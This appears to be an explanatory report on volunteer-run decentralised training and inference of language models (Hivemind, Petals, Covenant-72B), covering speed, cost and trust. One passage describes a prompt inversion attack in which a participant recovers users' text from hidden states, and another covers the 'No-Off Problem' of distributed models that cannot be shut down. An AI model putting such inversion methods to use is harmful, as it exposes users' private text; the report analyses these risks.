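Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM on 14 servers owned by individuals and university labs in Europe and North America. The servers' connections ranged from 100 to 1,000 megabits per second, and four were behind firewalls. The table compares this setup with a simulated network and with the best speeds offloading could reach in theory. The last column shows how quickly each setup processes a batch of 64 existing texts, as fine-tuning and bulk processing do.

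| Setup | Writing one text (tokens per second) | Reading 64 texts at once (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Petals, 14 real servers | 0.83 | 179.4 |
| Petals, 12 simulated servers, 100 megabits per second, 100 ms delay | 0.57 | 44.3 |
| Offloading, one A100, upper bound | 0.18 | 170.3 |
| Offloading, three A100s, upper bound | 0.09 | 325.1 |

The real network generated text 4.6 times as fast as offloading could at best. A 100-token reply would take two minutes instead of more than nine, usable but slow for a conversation. Delay affected speed far more than bandwidth did. Cutting the simulated servers' connections from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits per second made no difference for short texts, but raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 more than halved the speed.

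The comparison looks unfair because Petals uses fourteen GPUs and offloading uses one. The 2023 follow-up addressed this by giving ten people one RTX 3090 gaming GPU each. Borzunov and colleagues found that each person got 0.043 tokens per second when everyone used offloading separately. When they pooled the same GPUs through Petals and all used it at once, each got 1.17 tokens per second on a fast network and 0.34 on one with 100 megabits per second of bandwidth and a 100-millisecond delay. Pooling was therefore about eight times as fast for everyone even on the slower network, which supports sharing hardware more strongly than the 14-server result does.

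Offloading compares better with Petals on large batches because it can load a layer once and use it on every text in the batch. On the real network, Petals was only 5% faster than the upper limit for offloading on one A100, and offloading on three A100s could in theory beat it easily. In the ten-person test, offloading processed 109.3 tokens per second for each user, compared with 28.1 for Petals at 100 megabits per second and 16.8 with the longer delay. Someone who wants to sort a million documents overnight would do better with offloading, provided their computer has enough ordinary memory to hold the model.

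Later models were easier to share. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 takes up about 35 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Three T4 GPUs running it through Petals generated 2.29 tokens per second, or 1.57 with a 100-millisecond delay, compared with 0.139 for offloading. Petals' software page advertises up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 and up to 4 for Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model.

Other groups have since tried to make decentralised systems faster. *Parallax* (2025) criticises Petals for having no overall scheduler to share requests among servers, and reports average throughput 1.58 times that of earlier decentralised systems. In speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) found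 that this can make decentralised systems slower, because all the guesses have to cross the internet.

### Can users trust the servers?

Petals' developers acknowledged that servers holding the first layers could work out a user's text from the numbers they receive. They advised anyone with sensitive data to use only trusted servers or set up a private network, perhaps with other labs that have access to the same data. They hoped that specialised hardware, or cryptography that computes on data without revealing it, might eventually solve the problem.

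The risk extends well beyond the first layers. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) split the 65-billion-parameter Llama model among four participants and treated the last one as the attacker. It saw only hidden states that had passed through three-quarters of the layers. Because the model's parameters are public, it could search for a text that would produce the same hidden states, and it recovered 88.4% of the tokens in a set of airline reviews. Adding random noise to the hidden states still left 79.5% recoverable in one test, and the defences they tried either badly damaged the model's output or required too many resources. A hospital or a researcher with confidential interviews would therefore need a private network and would lose the use of the public's GPUs.

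A server could also return false results, through a fault or on purpose. In 2022 Borzunov and colleagues suggested that servers deposit points as a pledge and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each input and output. Anyone who had the input could repeat the calculation and claim the pledge if a trusted third party confirmed a mismatch. But different GPUs can round the same calculation slightly differently, so requiring fingerprints to match exactly might wrongly implicate an honest server.

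In the 2023 paper, Borzunov and colleagues proposed special peers that would send test requests disguised as ordinary ones and ban servers that answered wrongly. Users could also run a request through two separate chains and compare the results, which would double the computation. Either method makes cheating riskier, but a user could still receive a false answer before anyone caught the server.

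### Why would anyone run a server?

People can use Petals without contributing a GPU, so demand may outgrow supply. In one test with twelve simulated servers, performance dropped by about 20% for each user when eight people used the system at once, which suggests that a modest network can serve several people at a time. Somebody still has to keep the servers running. An early release page for Petals gave two reasons to do so: people who host some layers get faster results themselves, and some may want to give back, as BitTorrent users do when they share files they have downloaded.

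The developers doubted that this would be enough and planned "bloom points", which people running servers would earn and could spend on faster service or perhaps exchange for other rewards. Points would encourage people to lend hardware but also to fake the work, so the scheme would need reliable checks for false results. It would also give priority to people who own GPUs. A researcher without one could still use Petals but would wait longest when the network was busy.

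## Who has used the tools since, and what limited their reach?

Hivemind's developers still maintain the library, while work on Petals had largely stopped by late 2024. Training over the internet has grown enormously, but companies run the largest projects, mostly on hardware from data centres.

### Is anyone still looking after the software?

Hivemind's latest release, version 1.1.12, came out on 3 January 2026, according to the Hivemind (2026) package page, and no newer one had appeared by mid-November. The release mainly adds ready-made packages for more kinds of computer, including Macs, so it is maintenance rather than a new method.

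That upkeep depends on a few people. Ryabinin and colleagues' software record lists 584 changes to the code from 34 accounts, and three of those accounts made 83% of the changes. In the latest twelve months it covers, seven accounts made 24 changes. It also lists almost 125,000 downloads in a month, but the number of people using the software is probably far smaller, because automated systems often reinstall a package every time they test a program.

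Petals has fared worse. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists its last release as version 2.2.0, which the developers published in September 2023, on the day the Falcon 180B model came out. At first they offered that model only through their chatbot, because they were unsure whether its licence allowed the Python interface that researchers need. At the end of October 2025, Ecosyste.ms showed no changes to the code since 7 September 2024. The Petals package page still advertises Llama 2, Falcon and BLOOM, all from 2022 or 2023. Anyone who wants to use a model with a different design has to write the support for it.

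In January 2023 the software developer Simon Willison tried Petals, the system built by Borzunov and colleagues, from Google Colab and found that it "worked exactly as advertised". The code may still run despite its age, but whether the public network works on a given day depends on which volunteers' servers are online. Users can check this on the Petals monitor, which tests which servers it can reach. The package page does not show whether any servers are online.

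### Who trained models with Hivemind?

Hivemind's developers, Ryabinin and colleagues, list projects that use the library and invite others to add theirs. In June 2026 the list had five entries: Petals, the image model from NeurIPS, sahajBERT, an add-on for the training toolkit PyTorch Lightning, and CALM. An older copy of the list has the same five.

CALM is a language model trained on a combination of Arabic datasets. Like sahajBERT, it learned by filling in hidden words. The entry shows that the approach was used for a second language, but it gives no test scores, so it doesn't establish whether CALM was better than existing models for Arabic speakers.

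The list leaves out some users, since projects have to add themselves. One missing project is OpenHydra, a newer network for running models on shared computers, which uses Hivemind's distributed hash table and whose website is titled *21st Century Counterculture*. The software record lists 17 code repositories that depend on Hivemind. Researchers, including the developers of NDIF and Parallax, have also compared their own systems with Petals.

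### The companies that followed

By 2025 several companies were working on the problem Ryabinin and Gusev had described. Gensyn's *GPT@home* makes much the same case and adds that cheaper shared computing would let researchers publish openly again instead of having to earn back their costs.

Some of these companies have visible ties to Hivemind. Ryabinin co-wrote the technical report on INTELLECT-1, a language model from Prime Intellect, although that run used a training system called PRIME. Pluralis Research developed a way to shrink the data that peers exchange in pipeline parallelism, which Ryabinin and colleagues had used in SWARM. Two accounts with "pluralis" in their names have opened issues in Hivemind's code repository. This suggests Pluralis staff worked with the library, but it doesn't show which of the company's runs used it.

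The table compares three large training runs over the internet with Llama 2, which Meta trained in a data centre. The compute column uses a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token of training text. The scores come from *Covenant-72B*, which tested all four models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) | Who could contribute | MMLU (%) |
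|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants | 32.7 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with suitable hardware | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10²³ | Meta only | 65.6 |

The need for "suitable hardware" excluded nearly everyone. Covenant AI expected each participant to bring at least eight B200 GPUs, and rewarded participants through the Bittensor blockchain. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. In an average round, 24 submitted work and the system used 17 of the submissions, so the average update drew on at least 135 B200s. INTELLECT-1 also used data-centre GPUs, with up to 112 H100s in 14 groups.

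Researchers without such hardware did gain access to the model's weights (its trained parameters), which Covenant AI released under the Apache License for anyone to use and modify. But the 72 billion parameters take up 144 GB at 16 bits each, or 36 GB at 4 bits, which is still too much for a single gaming card. A small lab would need to rent a larger GPU or split the model across several machines, as Petals was designed to do.

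Two smaller runs are closer to Hivemind's original idea. The 8.6-billion-parameter *Agora* run used mostly consumer GPUs, and Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a volunteer network, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). By contrast, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a later and larger project, in a centralised setting.

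### How far behind are they?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet-wide runs had taken about a thousandth of the compute used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B came out three months later but falls within the range Epoch AI gave for those runs. The comparison relies on outside estimates of companies' compute, so it is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

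Internet-wide training runs had been catching up with leading models, growing about twentyfold a year from 2020 while leading models recently grew fivefold a year. If both trends held, they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts the trends will hold, because the networks would need far more hardware than they have now. The largest active network it found had about a three-hundredth of the capacity of a leading data centre.

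Volunteers once assembled that kind of computing power. At its peak, Folding@home performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, 100 days would yield about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about forty times the compute used to train Covenant-72B and roughly what the previous generation of leading models used. This estimate excludes all losses from slow connections and from machines too small to take part.

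Adding participants also makes training less efficient. In DiLoCo, the method INTELLECT-1 used, each participant trains alone for many steps before the group combines the results. Longer stretches of separate training reduce network traffic but let the participants' copies of the model drift further apart. Going from one participant to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to reach the same quality. The loss would therefore be greatest for the kind of network Hivemind's developers had in mind, since its slogan refers to thousands of volunteers.

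The gap also matters to governments. Large data centres are easy to find and belong to few owners, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out, which makes them a convenient place to regulate AI. Regulating data centres would work less well if a scattered network could train a leading model.

### Were slow connections to blame?

Earlier critics thought the technology itself was holding volunteers back. *ATOM* (2024), which proposes a rival training method, objects that volunteer systems could train only models small enough to fit on each participant's machine, and that SWARM and Petals did too little about slow links. The first objection applies to DeDLOC but not to Learning@home, which spread one model's experts over many machines. The second is much weaker now that Covenant-72B has been trained over ordinary internet links with its GPUs computing about 94% of the time.

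Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no core technical barrier remains. The company has an interest in saying so, but Epoch AI similarly concluded that bandwidth is unlikely to stop decentralized training runs from growing soon, and that the harder question is who will supply the computers.

### Would payment bring more people?

Diskin and colleagues left open how to recruit volunteers. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), Alexander Long of Pluralis Research, a company that builds training networks, argues that unpaid contributors can never match the big companies' clusters. He proposes paying contributors with part-ownership of the model.

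Long bases the argument on three numbers. The paper puts Folding@home's peak, in March 2020, at 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 billion billion calculations a second), about half of Epoch AI's figure. Meta planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, with a combined theoretical peak of about 350 exaFLOPS. Bitcoin, which pays the people who run its machines, drew an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about seventy times what Meta's H100s would use.

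The first two numbers are good evidence that volunteers alone won't catch up with the leading companies. Bitcoin is weaker evidence, because its miners use machines that can't train a neural network, and they earn a currency they can sell at once, while a share in an unfinished model might turn out to be worthless. Hivemind's mission doesn't require catching up. The Bengali speakers needed a good model of their own language, and 40 people were enough for that.

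Covenant-72B is a more direct test of the effect of payment. Its rewards attracted at least 70 participants, not many more than the first Bengali run, but each brought far more powerful hardware than the Bengali volunteers had.

For someone with one gaming GPU, the sums are small. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose a market in which owners earn money by running models for others. They give prices from BeeNet, an early working version, where an owner earns 5.6 cents per million tokens. They assume a card that draws 350 watts and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 67 cents for a full day. What the owner keeps depends on how many requests the card can process at once:

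| Speed (tokens per second) | Earned per day | Left after electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.48 | –$0.19 |
| 400 | $1.94 | $1.26 |
| 1,600 | $7.74 | $7.07 |

These totals assume that customers keep the card busy all day. At 24 cents per kilowatt-hour, the owner would lose money even at 400 tokens per second.

Payment also gives people a reason to cheat, for instance by running a smaller model than the customer asked for. Volunteers had little to gain from that. Lin and Zhang would hold back each owner's earnings for a week and recheck a few jobs at random, with the owner losing everything held back if a check finds cheating. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

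p × d × E ≥ g

where p is the chance of a check, d is the chance that a check catches a cheat, E is the money held back and g is the gain from cheating once. Suppose an owner does 2,000 jobs a day. After a week, the market holds the pay for 14,000 jobs. If checks catch 90% of cheats and cheating saves at most the price of one job, checking one job in 12,600 is enough.

Mistaken accusations are a bigger problem, because an honest owner would also lose a week's pay. If honest owners will accept losing 1% of their income this way, they can be wrongly accused no more than 0.9% of the time. That limit could be hard to meet when different GPUs round the same calculation differently. Petals' developers faced the same difficulty with their own plan for points.

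Part-ownership would also change who benefits. Anyone can copy the finished weights from a Hivemind run, but in Long's scheme nobody may ever extract them, because a copy running more cheaply elsewhere would make the owners' shares worthless. Researchers would use the model much as they use a company's API today. They would have to buy access or earn it with computing power, so a lab with no money and no GPUs would be little better off than before.

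Long's main worry about such models is the "No-Off Problem". A company can shut down its data centre, but a model spread over many owners keeps running as long as enough of them stay online, and owners who leave lose income. As an emergency measure, Long suggests that outsiders could join a dangerous training run and ruin it with bad gradients. This would work only if the network's checks were imperfect, and it would not stop a model that had already finished training.

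### What a run asks of its organisers

Volunteers need only a computer and some patience, but somebody has to run the project. *Training Transformers Together* lists the engineering problems an organiser faces and explains how to set up a new run. The organisers of the Bengali project had help from Yandex and Hugging Face staff, some of whom had written the software.

A new group would find the recipe outdated. Hivemind's example for training ALBERT, the model behind sahajBERT, requires version 4.6.0 of Transformers, Hugging Face's model library, while Petals already required version 4.32 in 2023. The developers build and test Hivemind mainly for Linux. They describe Mac support as partial and Windows support as experimental, though most gaming PCs run Windows. These obstacles probably put some groups off, but they can't explain why professional machine-learning researchers didn't use the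 library more.

### Cheaper ways to get a model

For many of those researchers, the most likely reason is that they no longer needed to pool computers. In 2023, Borzunov and colleagues reasonably argued that offloading and compression had limits and that paid services were too inflexible. Those objections still apply to the largest models, but much smaller ones have become good enough for many tasks.

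INTELLECT-1 shows how quickly this happened. Epoch AI estimates that it was about as capable overall as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, an open-weight model from around the same time with less than a sixth as many parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the smaller model takes up 3 GB, so it fits on an ordinary gaming card. Its user can also read and change the hidden states without sending anything across the internet.

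Someone who only wants text can pay for it. BeeNet charges 8 cents per million tokens for models that fit on one consumer GPU. Generating a million tokens one after another with Petals would take two weeks at the speed it reached with BLOOM on 14 real servers, or 46 hours at its advertised top speed for Llama 2. Those models are larger than BeeNet's, so the comparison isn't exact, but a researcher would need a strong reason to choose Petals.

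Two newer tools for sharing computers, OpenHydra and Mesh LLM, have adapted to this by not depending on finding hundreds of strangers. OpenHydra lets people switch between its public network and a model on their own machine, which it advertises as running at 75 tokens per second. Mesh LLM helps people combine a few of their own machines to run a model too large for any one of them.

Universities can also pool the hardware they already have, as Ryabinin and Gusev suggested in 2020. *OpenTela* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for running models. It connects computing clusters and gives researchers a single service to send requests to. The paper reports that in 22 months the system served more than 1,000 researchers at several institutions and ran 142 models. Its developers work at places such as ETH Zurich and the University of Cambridge, so fairly well-equipped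 institutions are sharing with each other, but the system gave researchers steady access without relying on volunteers.

None of these routes gives a language community its own model, and that remains the best argument for training together. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, describes another way to take part, in which speakers of less-served languages contribute knowledge instead of computing power. Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company that builds language models, asked them to find digitised exam questions from their own countries, which it used to test models in different languages. Volunteers can do this without a GPU or much expense, but the lab still decides which model to train, whereas the Bengali volunteers had a say in that decision.
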